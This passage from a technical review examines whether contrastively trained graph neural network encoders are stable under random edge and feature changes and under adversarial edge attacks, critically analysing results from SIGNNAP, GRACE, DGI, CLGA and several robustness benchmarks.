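where the minimum covers every pair of views within a budget of dropped edges, and $\bar z$ is $z$ rescaled to length 1. If the result is positive, then even in the worst case the node's vector is closer to its own counterpart than to the average other node. Finding the exact minimum is impractical because there are too many combinations of edges. Yu and colleagues fix one view at a random sample and compute a lower bound over the other. They work out the smallest and largest value that each entry of the GCN's matrix could take, carry these ranges through the two layers, and add a penalty to the loss for nodes with a low bound.

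The penalty raised average compactness on Cora during training and improved classification with every method and data set tested, usually by one or two percentage points. But positive compactness is a weak condition. If the other nodes average a cosine of 0 with the anchor, compactness is positive even when the worst perturbation turns the anchor's vector by 80 degrees. Because the formula averages over the other nodes, one of them may also be much closer to the anchor than the anchor's own counterpart is. The minimum also covers only dropped edges, as the views do.

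### Changes that the loss does not register

Edge dropping removes edges but never adds them. One view may contain an edge that the other lacks, so the loss compares a node with and without a given neighbour, but only for neighbours it had in the original graph. In Cora, one pair of nodes in 675 shares an edge. An attacker might connect any of the other pairs, but those pairs are never connected during training, so the loss does not depend on how strongly the encoder reacts to such edges.

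Training on deletions could still help against insertions, because the same weights process both, but homophily limits the benefit. When a node's neighbours are similar, deleting edges gives the encoder almost no training on the dissimilar neighbours that an attacker would add. In the earlier mean-aggregation example, the node whose four neighbours all have the value 1 keeps its value as long as any of them remains. The two views in nearly every positive pair therefore already match, so the loss barely changes the encoder, even though adding one dissimilar neighbour would change the node's value considerably.

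A contrastive loss based on cosine similarity ignores the length of the representations. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of $w\cdot z - 1$, and a node has $w\cdot z = 1.6$. If a perturbation halves $z$ without changing its direction, $w\cdot z$ drops to 0.8 and the prediction flips, even though the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed vectors is still 1. Rescaling the representations to length 1 before classification prevents such flips but discards any information the lengths carried.

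### The mutual-information bound

Several of these methods come with a theoretical justification in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For SIGNNAP, Chen and colleagues state that

$$I(z_0^1;z_0^2)\ \ge\ \log K-\mathcal L,$$

so a low loss implies that a node's representations in the two views carry much information about each other.

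The derivation is in the 2020 version. The score that minimises the loss is proportional to the ratio

$$r = \frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)},$$

which says how much more often two vectors $u$ and $v$ occur together than they would if they were independent. For a negative pair this ratio averages 1, so the $K$ negatives together contribute about $K$. The loss in one direction is then about $\mathbb E\log(1+K/r)$, which is at least $\log K-\mathbb E\log r$. The last expectation is the mutual information by definition. With 1,024 negatives, $\log K$ is 6.93, so the bound can never guarantee more than that.

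The bound does not limit how far a representation moves. Mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of the vectors, a fact Veličković and colleagues use in one of their proofs, but the distances between vectors can change completely. Suppose node A has the value 0.1 or 0.2, depending on which edges are missing, and node B has 0.8 or 0.9. Swapping 0.2 and 0.8 is an invertible transformation, after which A has 0.1 or 0.8 and B has 0.2 or 0.9. Each value still identifies its node, so the two views carry as much information about each other as before. But A's two values are now 0.7 apart, and each is 0.1 from one of B's.

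High mutual information between views is thus closer to identifiability than to stability, since it is high whenever each vector identifies the node it represents. For GRACE, Zhu and colleagues prove a similar bound on the information that the two views' representations carry about the encoder's input. An encoder that copied its input would maximise that information, but it would also pass on every perturbation in full. The InfoNCE loss rewards stability in a way that mutual information does not, because it depends on distances through the cosines. Wang and Isola set the information-based reading aside for a different reason: optimising a tighter bound on mutual information often makes representations less useful.

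### Wrongly chosen negatives

SIGNNAP picks its negatives at random, so some of them will resemble the anchor. In the 2020 version, Chen and colleagues express the risk as a fraction. If $\mathcal K$ is the set of sampled negatives and $\mathcal M$ the set of nodes with representations very similar to the anchor's, the risk is

$$\mathcal R = \frac{|\mathcal K\cap\mathcal M|}{|\mathcal K|}.$$

The share of negatives that resemble the anchor, $\mathcal R$, tends to be low when the graph is large and the anchor has few similar nodes. With random sampling, $\mathcal R$ averages $|\mathcal M|/(N-1)$, where $\mathcal M$ is the set of nodes similar to the anchor and $N$ is the number of nodes in the graph. If 50 nodes resemble the anchor, 1,024 negatives will include about 3 of them on Pubmed and about 19 on Cora, which has a seventh as many nodes.

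A larger graph helps only if the number of similar nodes does not grow with it. Pubmed has three classes, so if every paper in the anchor's class counted as similar, roughly a third of the negatives would be wrong at any graph size. The number of negatives, $K$, also cancels out of the average risk, contrary to the 2020 version's claim that a larger $K$ increases it. But the number of wrong negatives does grow with $K$, and each one adds a term to the loss. This fits the finding that 512 negatives gave better accuracy on Pubmed than 1,024.

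Wrong negatives can make the loss reward instability. Suppose three of the 1,024 negatives have a cosine of 0.95 with the anchor because their surroundings differ from its own by only an edge or two, and the rest are at 0. Even if the anchor is perfectly stable, with $s = 1$, the loss is

$$\log\left(1+1021\,e^{-10}+3\,e^{-0.5}\right) \approx 1.05,$$

about twenty times what it would be without the three near-twins. To push them away, the encoder has to react more strongly to the few edges that distinguish them from the anchor, as the previous section explained, and the anchor's own vector will then move further when such edges change. If the near-twins end up at a cosine of 0.7 and the positive pair drops to 0.95, the loss is 0.28. The anchor has become less stable, and the loss has fallen by almost three quarters.

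GRACE and GCA use every other node as a negative, so nodes nearly identical to the anchor are always included, once in each view. BGRL and Graph Barlow Twins avoid this problem because they use no negatives. Chen and colleagues list random sampling of negatives as a limitation of SIGNNAP and leave a corrected version to future work.

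## Do contrastively trained representations move less when the graph changes at random?

Chen and colleagues measured SIGNNAP's stability directly, because a low contrastive loss does not show how far the representations move. They used a graph of 22,470 official Facebook pages in four categories, with edges for mutual connections between pages. For the cosine test from the first section, they made ten copies of the graph and removed a random 30% of the edges from each. This gave every test node ten vectors and a ten-by-ten table of the similarities between them. They averaged these tables over the test nodes and rescaled the result.

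The table below gives each encoder's mean rescaled similarity and its accuracy on the intact graph. DropEdge trains the GCN with ordinary supervision but removes a new random set of edges from the graph at every step. GCC (Graph Contrastive Coding), a contrastive method, builds its views from random walks around a node. The similarity for the plain GCN comes from the 2020 version of the paper, as the published article reports GCC in its place.

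| Encoder | Uses labels | Drops random edges in training | Mean rescaled similarity | Accuracy, intact graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | yes | no | 0.792 | 66.4% |
| DropEdge (GCN) | yes | yes | 0.857 | 66.1% |
| DGI | no | no | 0.804 | 69.5% |
| GCC | no | no (random walks) | 0.915 | 70.4% |
| SIGNNAP (GCN) | no | yes | 0.946 | 71.1% |

SIGNNAP comes out as the most stable, and dropping edges during training seems to help the supervised network too.

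### How much the similarity scores can show

Chen and colleagues rescaled the similarities so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. The means are comparable across encoders because the encoders must share one scale. If they had rescaled each encoder's table separately, no third copy of a node could be close to both of its two least similar copies, and this alone would keep the table's mean at or below 0.90. The means for GCC and SIGNNAP are higher than that. The ranking therefore also holds for the raw cosines.

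A common rescaling also leaves the ratios between the shortfalls from 1 unchanged. SIGNNAP's shortfall of 0.054 is 28% of DGI's and 38% of DropEdge's. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is twice the shortfall, so SIGNNAP's vectors moved about half as far as DGI's and about 60% as far as DropEdge's. The absolute distances are unknown because they depend on the lowest similarity, which Chen and colleagues do not report.

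A more serious problem is that the published means probably describe a single node, one Facebook page. In the 2020 version, Chen and colleagues describe the same experiment on one randomly chosen test node. The published article describes an average over test nodes, yet its figures for DropEdge, DGI and SIGNNAP match the earlier ones to three decimals. An average over many nodes is unlikely to match one node's values for three different encoders. We can't tell how typical this page is, and contrastive training fits some nodes much better than others, as the previous section explained.

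The test drops each edge independently with a probability of 30%, the same noise used to train SIGNNAP. A good score therefore shows that the encoder learned to ignore this particular kind of damage. This stability probably carries over to milder edge loss, but the score provides no evidence about added edges or altered features. Using the same noise in training and testing also favours SIGNNAP over DGI and the plain GCN, neither of which was trained on graphs with missing edges.

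DropEdge is the fairest comparison with SIGNNAP because it uses the same two-layer GCN and drop rate. Chen and colleagues say DropEdge scores lower because its objective is indirect: it only trains the model to give damaged copies of a node the same label, and many different vectors can produce that label. This is plausible, but DropEdge also learns from only the 80 labelled pages on this graph, whereas SIGNNAP's loss covers all 22,470. SIGNNAP also trains for 5,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for DropEdge. Its advantage may come partly from rewarding stability at far more nodes, for longer, rather than from the contrastive form of the loss.

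### Similarity without a measure of separation

Chen and colleagues do not report how similar the vectors of different pages are on the Facebook graph. Without that figure, a high similarity between copies is hard to interpret. Suppose all vectors have length 1, two copies of a node have a cosine of 0.6, and two unrelated nodes have a cosine of 0. Adding the same vector of length 3, at right angles to all the others, to every representation raises the cosine between the copies to 9.6/10, or 0.96. The distances between representations stay the same, and a linear classifier can cancel the addition by adjusting its constant terms, so the representations are no more stable for any practical purpose. Only the cosine between unrelated nodes, which rises from 0 to 0.9, would show that the copies' higher similarity came from the added vector.

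SIGNNAP's loss pushes different nodes apart, so this is unlikely to explain its whole score. However, the evidence on separation comes from another graph, Coauthor-CS, a network of computer scientists. Chen and colleagues report its silhouette score, which compares each node's distance to its own class with its distance to the nearest other class and ranges from −1 to 1. SIGNNAP scored 0.226, DGI 0.220 and the raw features −0.007. The two trained encoders are practically equal, and the score measures separation between classes, so it does not show whether nodes within a class remain distinguishable.

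### What an untrained encoder would score

The experiment also doesn't test an untrained encoder, which would show how much of the stability comes from training. Averaging over neighbours is somewhat stable even without training. Pages on the Facebook graph have about 15 neighbours on average. If 15 neighbours have feature vectors of equal length and a cosine of 0.2 with one another, the mean of their features has an expected cosine of about 0.92 between two copies of the graph that have each lost 30% of their edges. If the neighbours have orthogonal features, it is 0.7. These are raw cosines, so they can't be compared with the rescaled scores above, but they show that a randomly chosen node could score high because it has many similar neighbours.

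Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Multi-layer Contrastive Graph Neural Networks*, ran a similar test with missing features. Their method, AMC-GNN, extends GRACE by applying the contrastive loss to the output of every layer. They picked one random test node from Cora, made ten copies with 40% of the feature dimensions set to zero, and averaged the cosine similarities between the resulting vectors. The average was 0.503 for DGI, 0.838 for GRACE, 0.849 for AMC-GNN with a GCN encoder, and 0.859 for AMC-GNN with a GAT encoder.

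As a baseline, two copies of the raw features that each keep 60% of them have 36% in common, so their expected cosine is 0.36/0.6, or 0.6. A wide layer of random weights that replaces negative outputs with zero raises this to about 0.68, and averaging over neighbours can raise it further. An untrained GCN might therefore account for much of GRACE's 0.838. DGI's score is below even that of the raw features, which suggests that its training made this node's vector more sensitive to missing features. That would fit DGI's objective, which if anything rewards sensitivity.

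The Cora test has the same weaknesses as the Facebook test. AMC-GNN masks 30% of the feature dimensions in both of its training views, and GRACE masks features too, so both were trained on this kind of noise and DGI was not. The large gap between DGI and the other encoders is consistent with contrasting masked copies of a node making its representation more stable to masking. The gaps of 0.011 and 0.021 between GRACE and the two versions of AMC-GNN mean little because they come from one node.

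Shi and colleagues report class separation on the same graph. Of the two older methods, GRACE had a far more stable vector than DGI but a lower silhouette score, 0.156 compared with 0.207. AMC-GNN had the highest score, at 0.243. A separate experiment, in which they masked between 40% and 90% of the features, does not add evidence about stability, because the masking took place during training and each accuracy therefore comes from an encoder that had adapted to it.

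### Why clean accuracy is not evidence of stability

Most of the evidence for SIGNNAP is accuracy on intact graphs. Chen and colleagues tested it on six, using linear evaluation for the unsupervised methods. With a GCN encoder, it beat both DGI and GCC on five of them, usually by less than one percentage point in GCC's case. Against a GCN trained with labels, the results were mixed:

| Graph | Supervised GCN | SIGNNAP (GCN) |
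|---|---|---|
| Pubmed | 79.2% | 81.3% |
| Facebook | 66.4% | 71.1% |
| Coauthor-CS | 92.0% | 92.4% |
| Amazon Computers | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| Amazon Photo | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| Coauthor-Physics | 93.4% | 92.8% |

Some of the other baselines look too weak to support conclusions. On Coauthor-Physics, GRACE reached 72.9% in these experiments with 20,000 labelled nodes. Shi and colleagues got 95.6% from GRACE on the same graph with a tenth of the nodes labelled, and 93.6% from the raw features without any encoder. Chen and colleagues made the task harder by hiding the test nodes during training on this graph, but an encoder that does so much worse than the raw features was probably set up badly.

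Even where the accuracies are sound, they do not track stability. On the Facebook graph, DropEdge was more stable than the plain GCN but slightly less accurate. DGI was less stable than DropEdge but 3.4 percentage points more accurate. Accuracy is measured on the intact graph, so a model can score well even if its vectors move when edges are removed. As the previous section showed, GRACE is nearly as accurate without the part of its loss that rewards stability.

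Li, Yang and Chen (2026), in *ASPECT*, make the same point with a bound. Let $\mathcal E_v$ be the expected contrastive loss of node $v$, $R_v$ its largest expected loss under a set of allowed perturbations, and $S_v$ the farthest its vector can move under them. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement, then

$$R_v \le \mathcal E_v + L\,S_v.$$

Ordinary training lowers $\mathcal E_v$ but need not lower $S_v$. In experiments, PolyGCL, a contrastive method that learns its own graph filters, was more accurate than DGI on all nine intact graphs. With 10% of the features masked at random and 10% of the edges changed by an attacker, PolyGCL lost an average of 13.2% of its accuracy over six graphs, and DGI lost 9.1%. PolyGCL was still more accurate on all six, so a less robust encoder can remain the better choice. Because the masking was combined with an attack, the result does not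 isolate the effect of random noise.

### Depth and the choice of training noise

SIGNNAP also lost less accuracy than the baselines in deeper networks. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of layers from two to ten on the Facebook graph, the baselines fell from about 67% accuracy to nearly 30%, while SIGNNAP fell from 72% to nearly 60%. Two-dimensional plots of the ten-layer representations on Pubmed show the classes better separated with SIGNNAP than with the GCN, DropEdge or DGI. These results are evidence of identifiability, not stability, because over-smoothed representations also do well on the cosine test.

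They also found that SIGNNAP had the lowest training accuracy and the highest validation accuracy on the Facebook graph, which they attribute to its stable representations. A simpler explanation is that the supervised networks can adjust all their weights to fit 80 labelled pages, whereas SIGNNAP's encoder is trained without labels, which are used only to fit a linear classifier. This would reduce overfitting however much the vectors move under perturbation.

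In another set of experiments, Chen and colleagues trained with small Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise added to the features instead of dropping edges. On Pubmed, accuracy fell from 81.3% with dropped edges to between 77.0% and 77.8% with feature noise. The differences were often smaller on other datasets, and Gaussian noise did slightly better than edge dropping on Amazon Photo (86.3% against 85.7%). On Amazon Computers, combining dropped edges with uniform noise gave 58.7% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for dropped edges alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that edges in these graphs are less certain than features, so learning to tolerate missing edges is more useful.

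Chen and colleagues report only these encoders' accuracy on the intact graphs. A better test of stability would have measured how far the edge-trained encoder's representations moved under feature noise and how far those of the feature-trained encoders moved when edges were removed. That would have shown whether stability learned from one kind of noise transfers to another.

Chen and colleagues also judged the drop rate, the number of negatives and the temperature by accuracy, so their results don't show which settings give the most stable representations. On Pubmed, accuracy was highest at a drop rate of around 0.5, although they used 0.3 in the main experiments, following DropEdge. With a low rate, the two views hardly differ and the encoder has little to learn from them. With a high rate, too little of each neighbourhood remains to identify the node.

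### Noise that differs from the training noise

Recent studies test encoders on other kinds of random damage, but they measure predictions. No study seems to have measured how far contrastive representations move under random noise that differs from their training noise, with an untrained and a supervised encoder for comparison.

The closest evidence comes from *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which benchmarks twelve methods. It deletes up to half of the edges at random or adds Gaussian noise to the features, with a standard deviation of up to twice the features' scale. Two of the methods are self-supervised: BGRL, which trains on pairs of views without negatives, and GraphMAE, which reconstructs masked features. Neither uses InfoNCE, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about SIGNNAP or GRACE.

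After half of the edges were deleted, average accuracy over four graphs was 71.7% for BGRL and 72.8% for GraphMAE. GAT, which was trained with labels and not rewarded for stability, averaged 73.7%, a loss of only 1.5 points. Under the strongest feature noise, GAT averaged 74.0%, a loss of 1.3 points, compared with 70.9% for BGRL and 71.6% for GraphMAE. BGRL had the highest accuracy on WikiCS after the deletions, at 78.0% against 76.9% for the GCN. On these graphs, even an encoder without contrastive training can evidently stay accurate under random edge deletion and feature noise, so accuracy is a poor test of whether contrastive training adds stability. Accuracy also does not measure how far a node's representation moved if its predicted label stayed the same.

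Work on graphs that change over time offers a direct measure of how much representations move. Kooshafar compared 42 candidate measures on synthetic graphs in which communities merged gradually, nodes switched community abruptly or edges rewired periodically. She recommends the correlation between the size of each change in the graph and the size of the resulting change in the representations. An encoder whose representations never moved could not score well. But the measure does not distinguish real changes from errors in the data, so an encoder that correctly ignored edges that went missing by accident would also score worse.

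## Do contrastively trained representations withstand edges chosen by an attacker?

The answer depends on how the attacker chooses the edges. An encoder that is barely affected by random edge changes can lose nearly a quarter of its accuracy when an attacker who knows its weights chooses the same number of changes.

A random attack changes edges without using the model at all. A transfer attack optimises the changes against another model, usually a plain GCN, and reuses them. An adaptive attack optimises them against the very encoder and classifier under test, by working backwards from the prediction. Suppose a linear classifier prefers node $v$'s correct class by a margin $m_v$, and let $w$ be the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, as in the first section. If the entries of the adjacency matrix may take any value between 0 and 1, a slight change to the edge between $i$ and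 $j$ changes the margin at the rate

$$\frac{\partial m_v}{\partial A_{ij}} = w\cdot\frac{\partial f_v}{\partial A_{ij}},$$

where $f_v$ is the node's representation. The derivative on the right is the encoder's contribution, the direction and speed at which the representation moves. The vector $w$ comes from the classifier and picks out the part of that movement that affects the label. Prob-PGD, the attack from the second section, does not use $w$. A transfer attack uses both factors but takes them from the wrong model.

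For example, a mean-aggregation encoder might take two features per node and feed a classifier that uses only the sign of the first. A node has four neighbours with features $(1, 0)$, so its representation is also $(1, 0)$. Adding a neighbour with features $(1, -5)$ moves it to $(1, -1)$, which doesn't affect the label. Adding one with $(-1, 0)$ moves it less than half as far, to $(0.6, 0)$, but towards the boundary, and five such neighbours flip the label. An attack that maximises movement would add the $(1, -5)$ neighbour and make the encoder look safer than it is. So would a transfer attack computed on a model whose classifier relies on the second feature.

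### Defences that failed once attacks were adapted to them

Earlier research on defences had this problem. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) categorised 49 published defences and found that almost none of the original papers had tried an adaptive attack. They selected seven popular defences before running any experiments, then designed an attack for each.

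One of the seven, Jaccard-GCN, deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, because earlier attacks tended to insert such edges. An attacker who knows about the filter can search only among edges that pass it, and a first working version of this attack took about half an hour to develop. The equivalent for SVD-GCN took three days. SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified approximation, which makes the gradients too erratic to guide the search for edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues searched using a substitute for that step with more stable gradients, then tested the edges they found on the real defence. Changing 2% of the edges of Cora-ML pushed SVD-GCN's accuracy below 24%.

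On average, the adaptive attacks lowered the defences' robustness scores by 40% compared with transfer attacks from a GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. When the researchers tried every attack on every model, the attack designed for a given model was the strongest against it in 15 of 16 cases. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) reports adaptive attacks on five newer architectures, some of which proved more fragile than ordinary graph neural networks.

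Among the seven defences, GRAND is the closest to contrastive training. In addition to ordinary training with labels, it makes several randomly damaged copies of the node features and penalises disagreement between the resulting predictions. It was one of the few defences that kept some of their advantage under adaptive attack. It kept more on CiteSeer than on Cora-ML, but less than its original paper reported. Penalising disagreement between random copies may therefore help a little, but GRAND also differs from a GCN in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

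Even an adaptive attack gives only an upper limit on robustness. If the attack fails, the model may be robust, or the search may have missed the harmful edges.

### Contrastive encoders under adaptive attack

The evidence on contrastive methods had the same weakness. *Towards Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2021) reported, from experiments it describes as preliminary, that existing contrastive methods were vulnerable. Guerranti, Yi and colleagues noted in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) that such studies had typically relied on random noise or transfer attacks, and they ran adaptive attacks instead.

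Their protocol adds an attack to linear evaluation:

1. Train the encoder with its own contrastive objective, without labels.
2. Freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its representations.
3. Freeze the classifier too, and let an attacker add or remove up to 5% of the edges to make the predictions for all test nodes worse.

For comparison, Guerranti and colleagues trained a GCN with labels and attacked it in the same way. On node classification, they used random edge flips and two adaptive attacks, PR-BCD and GR-BCD, which follow the gradient through the classifier and the encoder. To save memory, both adaptive attacks examine only a random block of node pairs at a time. PR-BCD adjusts the edges gradually and rounds them to 0 or 1 at the end, while GR-BCD flips the most promising edges in batches. They averaged each result over 15 runs with different initial weights and reported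 the most damaging attack.

On Cora, 5% is about 270 edges, few enough for a careful attacker to escape the statistical tests that Jo and colleagues examined.

The table gives the relative drop in accuracy, which is the drop divided by the accuracy on the clean graph. GraphCL is a contrastive method that perturbs its views by dropping nodes, changing edges, masking features or sampling subgraphs.

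| Method | Cora, clean and attacked accuracy | Cora, random flips | Cora, worst attack | CiteSeer, worst attack | Pubmed, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (with labels) | 77.6%, 59.4% | 1.3% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| GraphCL | 72.0%, 54.7% | 1.6% | 24.0% | 21.9% | 27.3% |
| GCA | 79.1%, 61.6% | 1.0% | 22.1% | 27.5% | 27.8% |
| DGI | 83.2%, 75.7% | 0.7% | 9.1% | 7.5% | 5.3% |

All four methods would have looked safe if tested only with random flips. Under the adaptive attacks, GraphCL and GCA did about as badly as the GCN. Averaged over the three graphs, GraphCL's relative drop nearly equals the GCN's, and GCA's is 1.4 percentage points larger. The order of GraphCL and the GCN on Cora depends on the measure, since GraphCL has the larger relative drop but lost 17.3 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 18.2 for the GCN.

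These two methods reward agreement between randomly perturbed views, which evidently did not protect them against edges chosen by an attacker. One would expect this from a loss that averages over random views, since those views seldom or never connect a node to dissimilar ones.

DGI is a clear exception. Cora's standard test set has 1,000 papers, so the GCN lost about one correct prediction for every 1.5 edges changed, while DGI lost about one for every 3.6.

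These experiments did not measure how far the representations moved. However, a label can flip only if the node's representation moves at least the safe distance, so many representations must have moved that far with GraphCL and GCA. DGI did better, but its representations may have moved just as far, either in directions that don't affect the labels or from starting points further from the class boundaries.

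### Conflicting figures on a larger graph

Guerranti and colleagues also tested OGB-arXiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers. In their main table, the GCN's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 9.1%, a relative drop of 82.7%. The relative drop was 72.7% for GraphCL and 11.5% for DGI, while GCA ran out of memory. The researchers concluded that contrastive methods were more robust than the GCN on this graph.

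The full results in the appendix contradict this for GraphCL. The GCN fell from 68.2% to 49.6%, a relative drop of 27.3%, while GraphCL fell from 62.8% to 36.6%, a relative drop of 41.8%. The clean accuracies also differ between the two tables, so the figures probably come from different training runs. Without knowing which runs are right, it is unclear whether GraphCL was more or less robust than the GCN. DGI has the same figures in both tables and the smallest drop in each.

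### Whole graphs

A second set of experiments tested the classification of whole graphs from three collections, PROTEINS, NCI1 and DD. The three contrastive methods, InfoGraph, GraphCL and AD-GCL, had the three largest relative drops on both PROTEINS and NCI1. On DD, the supervised GCN had the largest drop, 87.6%.

To summarise such results, Guerranti and colleagues subtract the GCN's relative drop from each method's and average the differences over the collections. A positive result therefore means that the method is less robust than the GCN, although they state the opposite. Calculated from their definition, the averages are +18.6 percentage points for AD-GCL, +15.9 for InfoGraph and +6.7 for GraphCL, so all three lost more than the GCN. Guerranti and colleagues also conclude this, so the mistake is in their explanation of the sign and not in their finding.

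These experiments include a fairer comparison than the ones on nodes, because GraphCL and a supervised GIN had the same number of layers, width, learning rate and number of training epochs on each collection. GraphCL's relative drop was larger on all three: 38.9% against 30.2% on PROTEINS, 55.9% against 49.2% on NCI1, and 75.3% against 74.5% on DD. The spread between runs is large on PROTEINS and DD, so those gaps are weaker evidence than the one on NCI1. None of these results suggests that contrastive training helped.

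The same experiments show that a model can look highly robust if it is tested only with an attack that fails. On NCI1, random flips cut the GIN's accuracy from 76.0% to 54.5%, while PGD, an older adaptive attack with full access to the model, cut it only to 71.6%. PR-BCD cut it to 38.7%.

### Why might DGI hold up better?

Guerranti and colleagues kept the encoder settings of the original implementations, so the methods differ in more than their training objective. On Cora, the GCN has two layers of 16 units, while DGI and GraphCL have one layer of 512. This difference in depth matters because a second layer spreads the effect of an attacker's edge change to more nodes.

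Size alone cannot explain DGI's result, because GraphCL has the same depth and width on Cora and CiteSeer but lost about three times as much. If anything, the comparison with the GCN favors GraphCL, whose single layer should have been harder to attack than the GCN's two, but GraphCL did no better.

Guerranti and colleagues suggested that DGI holds up because it learns to recognise corrupted graphs instead of matching two views. They left this explanation to future research, and it still seems to be untested.

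Contrastive training could plausibly protect against edges chosen by an attacker. In DGI's corrupted graph, every node has neighbours that don't fit it. An attacker who connects a node to members of other classes creates a milder version of the same mismatch. If inserted edges move a representation mainly along the direction that DGI uses to score nodes as real or corrupted, and the classifier makes little use of that direction, the predicted label will stay the same.

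This would also reconcile the attack results with the random-damage tests in the previous section, where DGI's representations moved more than those of the other contrastive methods. DGI's representations could move more overall but less in the directions that matter to the classifier. One could test this by attacking a DGI encoder and measuring how much of the movement lies along the scoring direction. Training DGI and a view-matching method with identical encoders would show whether the objective matters.

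DGI's accuracy may instead have dropped less because its classifier has larger margins, since it was the most accurate of the four on Cora, CiteSeer and Pubmed. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that more accurate models also tended to be more robust. However, in the appendix's figures for OGB-arXiv, DGI was less accurate than the GCN on the clean graph and still had a much smaller drop, so accuracy cannot be the only explanation.

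The attacks may instead have worked badly against DGI, as PGD did against the GIN. A simple check would be to apply the edges found for GraphCL or the GCN to DGI. If they did more damage than the edges found for DGI itself, the search must have failed. The paper reports no such test. The experiments in *ASPECT* give DGI some independent support, since it lost less accuracy than PolyGCL under a mixture of masked features and attacked edges, but they don't show the cause either.

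### Turning the contrastive loss against the encoder

The attacks discussed so far target a classifier's predictions, and the attacker usually needs labels to compute them. A contrastive loss needs no labels, which makes it a convenient target. *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack on this loss called CLGA. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the edges and changes the graph to raise the loss, which the encoder is trained to lower.

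Because the loss compares two randomly damaged views, an edge missing from only one view can have a large gradient just because it makes the views differ. Such gradients tend to have opposite signs in the two views, so CLGA adds the gradients from the two views and averages over several pairs of views. The edges that still have large gradients are those that affect the loss regardless of which edges happen to be missing.

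CLGA is a poisoning attack, so the results concern the whole training procedure, not the stability of a fixed encoder. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier on Cora after GCA trained on graphs altered by different attacks. Metattack and MinMax use labels, with a GCN as a stand-in for the victim. DICE, the rule of thumb from the second section, needs only the labels. The random-walk attack is an older method that uses no labels and was designed for a different family of embeddings.

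| Attack | Uses labels | 1% of edges | 5% of edges | 10% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | yes | 75.9% | 69.3% | 61.7% |
| MinMax | yes | 76.2% | 72.2% | 61.7% |
| DICE | yes | 77.1% | 76.4% | 72.4% |
| Random-walk attack | no | 74.9% | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| CLGA | no | 73.2% | 71.9% | 68.1% |

With a budget of 1%, CLGA did the most damage of all, even though it had no labels. At 10%, Metattack and MinMax were clearly stronger. On CiteSeer, Metattack won at every budget and cut accuracy to 29.5% at 10%, compared with 53.7% for CLGA. Knowing the labels was thus often worth more than knowing the victim's training method. Zhang and colleagues do not report GCA's accuracy on the clean graph in these tables, so they show which attack is stronger but not exactly how much accuracy was lost. (In the experiments by Guerranti and colleagues, GCA reached 79.1% on clean Cora.)

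An attack on the contrastive loss can harm more than one task. In predicting missing links on Cora, CLGA with a 10% budget was the strongest attack in the comparison, narrowly ahead of Metattack. The damage also partly carried over to other models. A GCN trained on the graph that CLGA had altered by 10% was 76.9% accurate, compared with 79.5% after the random-walk attack and 63.3% after Metattack.

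Some attacks in the comparison did not get stronger as the budget grew, and Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that contrastive learning is robust to them. That does not follow for PGD and MinMax, because the researchers computed both attacks on a GCN and then transferred them to GCA. Versions optimised against GCA might have done far more harm.

A higher contrastive loss can mean that a node's two views have moved apart, that different nodes have moved together, or both. In two-dimensional plots of GCA's representations, CLGA and Metattack left more nodes crowded in the centre, between the classes. This suggests a loss of identifiability, but the evidence is weak because such plots distort distances.

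### The 2026 benchmark

The largest recent comparison, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), tested seven attacks on four ordinary graph neural networks and nine defended ones, using six graphs and 453,461 training runs. The tests covered both evasion and poisoning, and each attack could change between one and five edges to flip the label of a chosen node. The comparison included no contrastive encoders, so it does not settle whether they withstand such attacks, but its findings about fair testing still apply to them.

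The choice of target nodes can distort the results. Many studies follow Zügner and colleagues and pick 40 nodes, half by margin and half at random, which tends to leave out nodes with many links. Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets, including the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest degree and the ten with the lowest. Attacks flipped only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets, even in networks without a defence. Low-degree nodes were much more vulnerable, as the formulas for mean aggregation would suggest.

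They also tuned every model on validation data before attacking it, as someone deploying the model would. For one attack on a GIN, this changed the share of flipped targets by an average of 15 percentage points compared with fixed settings. Guerranti and colleagues did no tuning, and the relative drops they measured for GraphCL and GCA on Cora, CiteSeer and Pubmed were all within four points of the GCN's. Relative drops are not directly comparable with shares of flipped targets, but differences that small could easily be due to the settings. DGI's advantage over the GCN was 14 to 19 points, which is less likely to be due to the settings but still could be.

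Ngo and colleagues also included a simple baseline attack that picks edges by degree and features, without using gradients. On the three citation graphs, it was the least effective attack against undefended models. But it did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion settings against defended models, and in 26 of 30 settings against GRAND. Sophisticated attacks can evidently do less damage than a simple rule when they are computed on one model and used against a different one.

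For the same reason, the benchmark's low error rates for defended models don't prove that those models are robust. Attacks that changed one edge flipped an average of only 5% of targets for GNNGuard, a defence that removes suspicious edges. But most of the attacks were computed on a different model, and Ngo and colleagues excluded attacks designed to get around a specific defence. They also ran PR-BCD directly on the defended models and found little difference. This offers limited reassurance, because Mujkanovic and colleagues had to rebuild parts of some defences before gradients were useful for attacking them. On Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages, GNNGuard's error rate under attack was zero because it had deleted every edge in the graph.

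## Does it help to design the training views with an attacker in mind?

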